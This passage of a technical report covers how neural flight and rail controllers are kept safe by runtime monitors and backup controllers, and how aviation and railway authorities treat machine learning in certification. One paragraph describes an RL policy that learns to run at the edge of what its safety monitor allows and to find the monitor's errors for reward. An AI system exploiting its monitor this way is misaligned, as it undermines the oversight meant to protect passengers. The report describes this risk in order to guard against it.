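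In another test the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. This overshoot cannot happen in the simplified model behind the design. Singletary and colleagues attribute it to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. It did no harm, but if structural damage began at exactly 4 g, the limit would have had to be set lower to leave a margin.

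### Checking certificates during operation

A monitor can check a learned safety certificate while the system runs, instead of comparing the state with a recoverable set verified in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for neural barrier functions. Any single flight passes through only a tiny part of the state space, so the monitor verifies the function over the states that the system could reach soon rather than over the whole space.

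1. The monitor encloses all the states that the system could reach within a chosen time. It needs the limits on the policy's commands for this, but not the policy itself.
2. If this region doesn't touch the unsafe states, the monitor waits for the next observation.
3. If the region does touch them, the monitor searches for the edge of the safe set, where the barrier function is zero. The network's units compute max(0, x), so the function consists of many linear pieces, and the monitor can check each piece with a set of linear inequalities.
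4. If the barrier condition fails in any piece within reach, the monitor calls the backup.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to check a barrier network with two layers of eight units, but hadn't finished checking one with eight layers of 16 units after two hours. The monitor found violations in that larger network during operation. It raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A violation doesn't mean that the satellite would have crashed, only that the certificate is wrong at some state the satellite could reach.

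The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, within the 100 ms observation interval. Its guarantee requires every check to finish before the next observation, which the averages do not prove. Each check must also look two observation intervals further ahead than the backup needs. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can take longer near the edge of the safe set, because more pieces are within reach there. A slow check is therefore most likely when the backup is most urgent. The paper adds that the backup may not have enough time if the system is already very close to the edge.

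Giacobbe and colleagues check a supermartingale certificate, whose value V should fall on average, in a different way. A single rise in V proves nothing, because chance can cause it. Their monitor therefore places bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each step by

1 + λW,

where the score W is positive if V changed less favourably than the certificate promises, and the stake λ lies between 0 and 1. W is never below −1, so the wealth can't become negative. As long as the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ.

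In their example, a robot on its way to a target is allowed to slip in a quarter of its steps. Each slip scores 3/4 and each forward step −1/4, so with a stake of 1, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75. If the robot starts to slip in half of its steps, the wealth typically grows by about 15% per step. It reaches 1,000, the threshold for a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, after roughly 50 steps, or one second at 50 Hz. That is fast enough to notice that a slope has become slippery but may be too slow to prevent a fall.

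The guarantee covers false alarms, but a safety case depends mainly on missed violations. Giacobbe and colleagues measure in experiments how well the monitor detects violations, but they do not prove a limit on how long detection takes. Their method is suited to warning operators that a proof no longer applies. A system would still need a faster monitor to trigger the backup controller.

### Situations without a safe backup

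Runtime assurance works best where some simple action is always safe. A train can stop, a quadrotor can usually hover and an aeroplane at altitude can circle. During a landing, the usual backup is to climb away and try again, but this no longer works below a certain height.

Suppose an aircraft descends towards the runway at 3.5 m/s. The monitor, the switch and the aircraft's response take one second, during which the aircraft loses 3.5 m. If it then accelerates upwards at 1 m/s², it loses another 3.5²/2 = 6.1 m before it starts to climb. Below about 10 m, in roughly the last three seconds of the descent, it will touch the ground even if the monitor switches to the backup controller. A brief touch may be harmless if the aircraft is above the runway with its wings level, but if it is beside the runway, switching at this height is too late.

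For those seconds, the backup would have to be a second controller that can complete the landing, using runway position data as precise as the policy's. This design can work if conventional instruments provide that data, but if only the neural network can locate the runway, the monitor has no backup to switch to. The monitor can still block descent below 10 m unless the aircraft's position and speed make a safe touchdown certain, but wind and sensor errors after that point can make the landing unsafe.

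A similar difficulty arises when designers chose the policy because no conventional controller can do the job, such as flying a badly damaged aircraft. The recoverable set of any simpler backup may then be very small or empty.

### A monitor with no independent sensor

A monitor can only protect the system from dangers that its sensors detect. In the taxiing demonstration, the monitor had satellite positioning, which the network didn't use. If someone jams the satellite signal and glare hides the painted line, only the measured accelerations remain. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in these measurements shifts the estimated position by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and by 18 m after a minute. The third monitor can therefore estimate position through a short outage but can't guide a whole taxi route.

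Where there is no second sensor, developers can have the network estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that gives a position μ and a standard deviation σ for each feature it detects in a camera image. Training of this kind minimises

ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

where y is the true position. If the network reports a small σ and is wrong, the second term becomes large. If it always reports a large σ, the first term does. The best value of σ is the typical size of the error, so a monitor can reject an estimate when σ is too large for a safe landing.

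This works in conditions that resemble the training images. In fog unlike any in those images, both μ and σ may be wrong, because the same weights produce them. The method also assumes normally distributed errors, which gives very large errors almost no probability. The network's own uncertainty estimate can reduce the number of bad landings, but it is not an independent check.

Auto GCAS has a related problem because it relies on the aircraft's navigation system and on stored terrain data. If the navigation system wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and does not start a manoeuvre if a supporting system has failed. This prevents harmful manoeuvres but leaves the aircraft unprotected until the fault clears. A human pilot can take over the task of avoiding the ground, but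 an aircraft flown by a neural policy would need a second backup that works without the failed sensor.

### Errors in the recoverable set

The proof that the backup works covers only a model of the aircraft. The Guardrails model has eight state variables, treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. These simplifications make it possible to simulate the backup in every cycle, but they also cause errors like the overshoot past 4 g. Simulating in steps adds another error, because the path could cross a limit between two steps without the monitor detecting it.

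Engineers can allow for wind and model error by keeping a margin from the edge of the recoverable set. If they know bounds on both, they can replace the single simulated path with a region that contains every possible path and require the whole region to be safe. But the region widens with time, and with loose bounds and a long manoeuvre it may become so wide that the monitor never lets the policy take control.

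This is still an easier problem than verifying the policy. The backup usually performs only a few manoeuvres, so engineers can test it thoroughly. F-16s with Auto GCAS, for example, always recover by rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. Developers can measure how much height the aircraft loses during this recovery at many speeds and dive angles, which they could not do for every manoeuvre a neural policy might command.

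### How often the backup takes over

A cautious monitor is safer but can make the policy useless. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery isn't a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

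Frequent interventions are also a safety problem, because no monitor or backup is perfect. The rate of accidents is approximately

(interventions needed per hour) × (probability that an intervention fails).

If an intervention fails once in 100,000 cases and the policy needs one every 100 hours, interventions fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹, the policy must need the backup no more than once in 10,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS is 98% reliable. If this means that it fails in one of every 50 emergencies, it still saves most of the pilots who need it. But a policy with no other protection could need it no more than once in 20 million hours to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. The policy's behaviour affects how often the train depends on its backup, even though it doesn't affect the train's stopping distance.

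Random commands can trigger interventions by chance. If the monitor rejects elevator commands more than four standard deviations from the mean, a pitch controller that draws 180,000 commands an hour will cause about 11 rejections an hour. In a latched design, each rejection switches control to the backup controller for a while. Clipping the draws before they reach the monitor removes this problem.

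Testing is much easier when engineers can separately measure how often the policy needs the backup and how often an intervention fails. Testers can't show directly that a policy causes fewer than one accident in a billion hours, but they can show that it needs the backup less than once in 10,000 hours by running it for about 30,000 hours without an intervention. They must also show that at most one intervention in 100,000 fails, which takes about 300,000 successful trials from representative starting conditions. Multiplying the two rates to get the accident rate is valid only if the situations that make the policy err are not also the ones that make the monitor or the backup fail.

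### Failures with a common cause

The most direct common cause is a shared computer. If the policy uses all the memory bandwidth when the monitor needs it, the monitor may run late, making Δ longer than the engineers assumed. The monitor and the backup therefore need their own processor or proven isolation from the policy. They also need their own power supply if a short circuit in the policy's computer could otherwise disable them too.

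The environment can link failures that seem independent. Many trains measure speed by the rotation of their wheels. On slippery rails, braking wheels turn more slowly than the train moves, so the measured speed is too low when the braking distance is longest. If the monitor measures 40 m/s when the train is moving at 41 m/s, and the brakes achieve only 0.6 m/s², the train needs 1,495 m to stop. A monitor that allows for 1,092 m is 403 m short. Wet leaves on the track can cause both the low speed measurement and the weak braking. A radar that measures speed over the ground would remove the speed error.

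Training can create a link too. If a policy learns with the monitor switched on and its reward depends on speed, it may learn to drive as close to the limit as the monitor allows and rely on the backup to brake. If the monitor permits too much speed on some kind of curve, the policy will tend to find that error through trial and error, because going faster earns a higher reward. Developers can make this less likely by penalising every intervention during training. They should also test the policy in simulation with the monitor switched off, to reveal the unsafe commands that it normally hides.

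## What aviation authorities accept

A monitor and a backup controller can contain a neural policy's errors, but the manufacturer still needs an authority to accept the evidence. The remaining obstacle is premise 4, that certification requires behaviour traceable to written requirements and a network's behaviour is traceable only to its training data. How serious this obstacle is depends on how critical the function is. At DAL D, the existing software standard does not require the traceability that networks lack. At DAL C, European guidance allows planned evidence about data and training instead. At DALs A and B, where most flight controllers belong, the authorities and industry have not agreed on a substitute.

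### From requirement to code in DO-178C

DO-178C requires every piece of code to be traceable to a requirement. Suppose a system requirement forbids an autopilot from raising the nose near a stall. Developers turn this into a high-level software requirement, for example that the elevator command must not be nose-up below 1.1 times the stall speed. They refine that into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code, in this case an "if" statement, without further information. Trace data records the links in both directions, so a reviewer can find the code for any requirement and the requirement for any code.

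Testers derive their test cases from the requirements, for instance by choosing airspeeds just below and just above a limit. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the program they execute, a measurement called structural coverage. If the tests never reach a line, the developers have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the line doesn't belong in the program.

The standard requires more test coverage at higher levels. At DAL C, the tests must execute every statement. At DAL B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At DAL A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own. For the decision "if the aircraft is slow and airborne", this takes three tests: slow and airborne, slow and on the ground, fast and airborne.

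At DAL D, developers still write high-level requirements, trace them to the system requirements and test the program against them. But DO-178C does not require them to trace source code or measure structural coverage, so they do not have to explain what a particular weight in a network is for. Premise 4 therefore fails at DAL D even without new guidance.

### One test that covers a whole network

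At higher levels, a network passes the coverage requirement too easily. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. In the ACAS Xu network described earlier, one inference runs the same multiply-add instruction 13,000 times. Some of its 300 hidden units will almost certainly receive a positive sum and others a negative one, so the same test also covers both outcomes of max(0, x). An untrained network with random weights would achieve the same coverage.

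The network's behaviour depends on which units output zero. With 300 hidden units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations in theory, although far fewer can occur with only five inputs. Each test covers one combination. If the stall rule in a hand-written program is untested, a coverage report shows that its line never ran. A network has no separate line for the stall rule, so tests can reach full coverage without testing it.

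### Learning assurance

The European agency EASA has proposed to fill this gap with learning assurance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines the term as planned and systematic actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust. Written requirements remain, but the evidence that the program meets them now comes from the data, the training and tests of the trained component.

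Developers first declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which the network is meant to work. For a network that recommends cruising altitudes, the domain might cover certain aircraft weights, air temperatures and winds. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the domain guides how developers select, collect and prepare the data. If the domain includes temperatures down to −70 °C and the data stops at −55 °C, a reviewer can see the gap without understanding the network's parameters.

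Developers have to show that the data is complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative. They also document how they produced each version of the network, from raw data to the final training run. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this record as a form of traceability, because engineers can use it to trace a wrong output back to its cause in the data. This differs from the trace data in DO-178C, which links code to requirements.

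One objective in the concept paper calls for quantified limits on how much worse the network may perform in service than in tests. The simplest limit comes from statistics. If the network gives bad advice in a share p of all situations and in a share p̂ of n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

To be 99% confident that the two shares differ by less than one percentage point, developers need about 26,500 test cases that they did not use in training. For a tenth of a percentage point, they need 2.6 million. The test cases must also occur in the same proportions as in service, which is why the authorities emphasize representative data. An error limit of one percentage point may be enough for a system that advises a pilot, who can ignore bad advice, but it is of little use for a controller that issues 180,000 commands an hour.

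### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes the first V as designing the function and the second as replicating it on the aircraft's computer.

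1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and declare its operational design domain.
2. They collect data and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the network on the ground and verify it against the requirements, which completes the first V.
4. They record the trained network in an unambiguous description that lists every operation and weight and leaves out anything concerned only with training.
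5. Programmers implement this description as software under DO-178C, or as electronics under the corresponding hardware standard, DO-254.
6. Testers check on the final hardware that the network has kept the properties verified in step 3.

This process restores most of the chain. A reviewer can trace each line of code to an operation in the description, and each stored number to a weight. The only link reviewers cannot trace in the old way is between the requirements and the weights, in step 3, so learning assurance has to supply the evidence for it.

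For the second V, Valot and colleagues calculate how far the deployed network may depart from the trained one. Let f be the correct output, f₁ the trained network's output and f₂ the deployed network's output. For any input,

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

Suppose a network that estimates fuel consumption is allowed errors of up to 2.0%, and the trained network's largest error on the test data is 1.7%. The deployed network may differ from the trained one by up to 0.3 percentage points. If the trained network's largest error were 2.0%, the deployed version would have to match it exactly.

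A more detailed description keeps this difference smaller. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. The lowest gives only the mathematical formulas, the next adds number formats and the treatment of overflow, and the third fixes the order of every operation. The highest also assigns operations to hardware units and fixes the rounding, so that the deployed network reproduces the trained network's outputs bit for bit. This leaves the whole error allowance for training, but it ties the developers to one compiler and one chip. If the policy samples its actions, comparing the trained and deployed networks is meaningful only when both receive the same random numbers.

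### Time, memory and hardware of the deployed network

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA about a draft industry standard, "once deployed, an ML model is software". The usual software rules therefore apply. At DALs A to C, source-code review covers worst-case timing, memory use, overflow, floating-point arithmetic and competition for shared resources. On a multicore chip, the applicant must also address interference between cores under AMC 20-193.

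A small feed-forward network's memory use is as predictable as its running time. If the program reuses its buffers, the ACAS Xu network needs only 400 bytes beyond its weights to hold the outputs of two layers, whatever the input. A pseudo-random generator also causes little difficulty, because it is a few lines of code that a reviewer can trace to a requirement.

Larger networks need accelerators, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that certification will require these chips to be predictable and traceable, and to verifiably preserve the network's meaning. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the platform in service must stay consistent with the one the applicant validated. After any change, the applicant must analyse which objectives need new evidence. This favours the frozen builds described earlier.

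### The AI Act's route into aviation law

Most of these objectives are guidance and not yet law. In the European Union, the binding rules will come through the AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation safety law, the Basic Regulation, so that future aviation rules take them into account.

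EASA is preparing those rules in a task called RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis for the work. The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 of November 10, 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning (from examples with correct answers) and unsupervised learning (from examples without answers). Reinforcement learning is to follow.

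The proposal's scope also depends on how much authority the system has. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels. At Level 0, AI analyses information in the background. At Level 1, it assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2.

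Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework sets deliberate boundaries, such as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and preventing safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. The second boundary would exclude the neural simplex design described earlier, which retrains its network during operation. It would not exclude a stochastic policy with fixed weights, because drawing random numbers does not change the weights.

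NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications individually. It sets requirements for each project in special conditions and certification review items, which it bases on the concept paper. The concept paper has no legal force, but its contents can become binding on a particular applicant in this way.

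### What the concept papers allow

Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in applications whose learned components contain nothing at DAL A or B. EASA cites limited operating experience and the lack of a known way to meet some objectives for the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, the limit is DAL D. Reinforcement learning is left to a later update.

That update is Proposed Issue 03, which EASA published on June 3, 2026, for consultation until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 automation (EASA, 2026). It is draft guidance, so applicants can use it to prepare for discussions with EASA but cannot rely on it to obtain a certificate.

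*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters of the draft, reports that EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Since developers cannot show which rule produced an output, they can instead show that the system was operating within its declared conditions. EASA also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within bounds.

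For Level 3, the post describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring that an attentive human would do. This resembles the monitors used in runtime assurance. A fast controller would need something like it, because a pilot can disconnect a pitch controller but cannot judge 50 commands a second. EASA told the conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

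### A draft standard up to DAL C

Applicants usually show compliance by following an industry standard that the authorities recognise, such as DO-178C. For machine learning, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing a standard designated both ED-324 and ARP6983. The first issue covers supervised learning done on the ground, for systems whose safety assessment requires no more than DAL C. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. The second issue is to cover further techniques, including reinforcement learning.

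The committee has had trouble agreeing. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. It is unclear whether it kept to this schedule, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, posted in August 2026, still calls the standard forthcoming. After publication, EASA and the FAA would each have to recognise the standard before it became an accepted means of compliance.

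According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking. The FAA wants evidence about the network that ends up on the aircraft, and objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead.

| Document | Status | Learning covered | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Supervised, with first objectives for unsupervised | DAL C for supervised, DAL D for unsupervised; Levels 1 and 2 |
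| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Limited criticality, no learning in service; Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Includes Level 3 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Industry standard, in draft in August 2025 | Supervised, on the ground only | DAL C |

### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

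The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants to use existing methods except where they are clearly inadequate. It will start with networks that do not change after deployment and with low-criticality functions, and it regards experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain experience. Under the roadmap, applicants will have to show that the system's decisions are traceable to requirements. They will not have to trace every weight, because tests of the outputs can provide part of the evidence.

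When existing guidance does not cover an issue in a project, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace went through this process with a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in which a compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a function at DAL D, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

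Collins first submitted a paper describing the network's design and intended use, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the results of tests against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of showing compliance, which the FAA approved as an issue paper. The method applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. It is the clearest evidence that an authority can accept a neural network, although an issue paper establishes how to show compliance and is not a certificate.

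The example was also an easy one. The older algorithm can presumably supply a correct answer for any test case, so developers can generate as much test data as they need. A late recommendation or an occasional poor one does no harm. A controller that moves the elevator has no such source of correct answers, and a late or poor command can do harm.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence: the network's precision compared with the expected outputs, its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain, expected error, statistical confidence in its outputs, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. Sensitivity is close to the Lipschitz constant used in the proofs described earlier, so a proved bound on that constant could serve as evidence. Since all six concern the finished network or its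 data, an applicant could in principle satisfy the FAA without following a W-shaped process.

### Approvals and cooperation in 2026

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve its first AI systems by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun would probably come first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. It is unclear whether either type has received approval. EASA's September 2026 overview of its recent work lists guidance, the rule proposal and research projects, but no approved product.

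Separate American and European requirements would force manufacturers to certify the same network twice. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported in June that the leaders of both agencies will regularly review certification pathways, flight deck automation and data sharing. An existing agreement allows the agencies to accept each other's findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest using the agreement for AI and running joint pilot projects, because the agencies are unlikely to harmonise their rules soon.

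### Why reinforcement learning comes later

Most of the evidence described so far assumes supervised learning, where every test case comes with a correct answer. The FAA's "precision" and the trained network's 1.7% error in the fuel example both compare the network's output with that answer. A pitch controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such answers, because nobody knows the correct elevator angle for each instant. Its training algorithm instead assigns a reward to whole stretches of flight.

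A second problem is that a pitch controller's commands determine which pitch angles it encounters next, whereas a network that reads runway signs has no influence on which signs it sees. A test set collected with one version of the control policy may therefore not represent the situations that the next version gets into. The simple statistical bound also requires independent observations, and the individual observations from a flight are not independent. Developers can use whole flights as test cases instead, but they then have far fewer test cases.

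The third problem is that the reward formula turns the requirement that the aircraft must not stall into a penalty. Training can then produce a policy that stalls on rare occasions, if the reward gained elsewhere outweighs that penalty. Reviewers therefore have to check both the formula and the behaviour it leads to.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an established method for building safety arguments about supervised learning, because the original does not directly apply to reinforcement learning. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes an approach based on how critical and how autonomous the application is.

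Training a second network to imitate the reinforcement-learned policy would formally avoid the restriction, because imitation is supervised learning, but developers would still have to show that the original policy's outputs are correct. Learning assurance requires them to show that their labels are correct, and those outputs would be the labels.

The ACAS Xu networks avoid this problem because they imitate a table of scores that engineers can treat as the specification. Comparing a network's outputs with every entry in the table therefore tests it against all its requirements, and a safety net can correct any errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that this approach satisfies two of EASA's verification objectives by construction, whatever network the developers choose.

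The comparison covers only the points in the table, and most real encounters fall between them. An earlier study of the same idea proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds, which it divided into 304,000 boxes. Most flight controllers have no table to start from.

### Whether a monitor lowers the network's level

Loss of pitch control can be catastrophic, so the pitch function as a whole is at DAL A. ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, lets engineers assign lower levels to independent parts of a conventional system if an error in one part alone cannot cause the accident. For a catastrophic failure condition, they can develop one part to DAL A and the other to DAL C. With the monitor and the backup at DAL A, the neural policy could then be at DAL C, the highest level that learning assurance covers.

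Industry's case for runtime assurance is mainly that extra rigour in developing the policy adds little safety if engineers can prove that the monitor intercepts every dangerous command. A conventional program with such a monitor would qualify for less rigorous development, and supporters see no reason to treat a neural network differently.

EASA has been more cautious. Issue 02 states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". An AI/ML constituent is the network plus the conventional programs that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. On a narrow reading, the rule only stops developers from lowering the network's level by adding a checking program inside the constituent, and a separate monitor outside it could still justify DAL C for the whole constituent.

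Bezzecchi and colleagues read the restriction more broadly. They write that a learned component gets no credit for being part of a larger system and must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. This leaves open how engineers assign the level, which an applicant would have to settle with EASA before basing a design on it.

Caution is justified because the ordinary rule requires independence, but a policy and its monitor can share sensors or a computer, or be misled by the same environment. Developing a policy to DAL C also does not show how often it will need the backup. Developers can address both concerns with evidence, such as measured intervention rates, but the authorities have seen little of it so far. EASA has promised to revisit the restriction when there is more experience.

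The FAA's practice does not settle whether a neural network can get relief from requirements for being a small part of a larger software product. Collins's network got none, but it was already at DAL D, the lowest level with any requirements, so there was almost nothing to relax.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would also let EASA lower a system's required level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. A function at DAL B might then drop to DAL C, but a pitch controller whose failure could destroy the aircraft would keep its level.

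### Three controllers under the present rules

The table shows how these rules apply to three examples. The second and third are versions of the pitch controller, and both have fixed weights in service.

| | Supervised cruise-level adviser | Reinforcement-learned pitch controller with a verified backup | Sampling pitch controller with sole authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can correct an error | The pilot | The monitor and the backup | Nobody in time |
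| Assurance level | D | A for the function, disputed for the policy | A |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Covered | Not covered because of the training method | Excluded because of the level |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Covered | Not covered because of the training method | Excluded because of the level |
| FAA | Agreed method exists for a similar function | Case by case | Case by case, with no agreed guidance for DAL A |

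The adviser has a route to approval in both the United States and Europe. In the United States, an applicant can follow Collins's example. In Europe, EASA can turn the objectives of Issue 02 into requirements for the project. Most of the work is defining the operational design domain, documenting the data and testing the network. The network's timing and arithmetic should not cause problems.

For the pitch controller with a backup, engineers can certify the monitor, the switch and the backup with existing methods if all three are conventional programs. There is no accepted method for certifying the policy itself, even if the authority agrees to assign it DAL C. The applicant would have to negotiate one, probably using the draft objectives for reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03. An experimental aircraft or a drone in a remote area is a more realistic first step than an airliner. A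 manufacturer that wants approval sooner could replace the policy with a supervised network, if it can find a source of correct answers for training.

Issue 02 excludes the sampling controller because it has sole authority over a function whose failure would be catastrophic. It would still be excluded if its designers removed the random draw and sent the mean command. If they put the same random draw into a cruise-level adviser, that function would remain at DAL D. They would have to test the advice over the whole range of the draw and explain to pilots why it changes when nothing else has, but they would not need a different kind of certificate.

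## What railway authorities accept

The European standard for railway software advises against machine learning in every function that has a safety integrity level (SIL), even though learned controllers should be easier to introduce on railways than in aviation. When something goes wrong on a train, the safest response is usually to stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. However, the train in the runtime assurance example needed 1,092 m to stop from 144 km/h, so the decision to brake has to come more than a kilometre before the danger.

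Fully automatic metros have run since the 1980s, starting in Kobe and Lille. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that these metros communicate with special equipment along their tracks. Developers of autonomous trains want them to run on existing lines without such equipment, so the trains have to read signals and detect obstacles with their own sensors. Most of the railway debate about machine learning concerns these perception tasks rather than brake control.

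### From hazard analysis to authorisation

Three European standards shape the evidence that railway authorities accept. EN 50126 covers the whole process from hazard analysis to operation. EN 50129 covers the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. EN 50716 covers software, and in 2023 it replaced EN 50128, the long-standing railway software standard, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a presentation for the International Union of Railways, says that neural networks conflict with these standards. EN 50716 requires each part of the software to match its detailed specification, but nobody specifies the rules that a network learns.

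Engineers first list the hazards, such as a train exceeding its permitted speed. They set a tolerable rate for each hazard and derive a SIL for the function that prevents it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where speed profile control is at SIL 4 and door management is at SIL 3. The SIL determines which software techniques developers should use. An independent assessor then examines the plans and evidence.

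The safety authority authorises a whole vehicle or fixed installation. Boucault and colleagues, who work for the French authority EPSF, stress that equipment with a learned component will get no separate authorisation. The applicant has to show what the component contributes to the safety of the entire train.

### Three ways to accept a risk

Regulation 402/2013, the European Union's common safety method, gives applicants three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They can follow recognised rules, such as standards, or compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe under the same conditions. Otherwise, they have to estimate the risk explicitly. For an explicit estimate, the regulation sets targets of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour where a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident and 10⁻⁷ where it could directly cause a critical one.

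An applicant can hardly use the first two ways for a learned obstacle detector, because there is no recognised method for developing one and no similar system with a long safety record, which leaves the explicit estimate. However, the regulation allows a less strict target if the applicant can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. On most lines, human drivers watch for obstacles, and at 144 km/h on a dark night they can't see a fallen tree a kilometre away either. The applicant might therefore argue that the detector only has to match a driver, but someone would first have to measure how often drivers miss obstacles.

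### What "not recommended" means

Table A.3 of EN 50716, the standard in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), rates techniques for designing software architecture. It rates "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" (line 13) NR, "positively Not Recommended", at SIL 1 to 4. At Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, the table has a dash, which means no recommendation for or against.

Developers may still use a technique rated NR, but they must write down their reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a document to which the plan refers. The same table gives an NR to some conventional techniques, including backward recovery, which resets a program to an earlier state after a fault. But the rating weakens the developers' position, because the assessor has to accept their choice only if they correctly apply one of the combinations of techniques that the standard approves. The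 assessor may reject any other combination, even if the developers justify it.

The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, is slightly more permissive. It makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and recommends against it at higher levels, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares the two standards and also lists two other ratings from EN 50716.

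| Level | AI in EN 50716 | AI in IEC 61508 | Traceability in EN 50716 | Safety bag in EN 50716 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Integrity | No recommendation | Not applicable | Recommended | No recommendation |
| SIL 1 | Not recommended | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Recommended |
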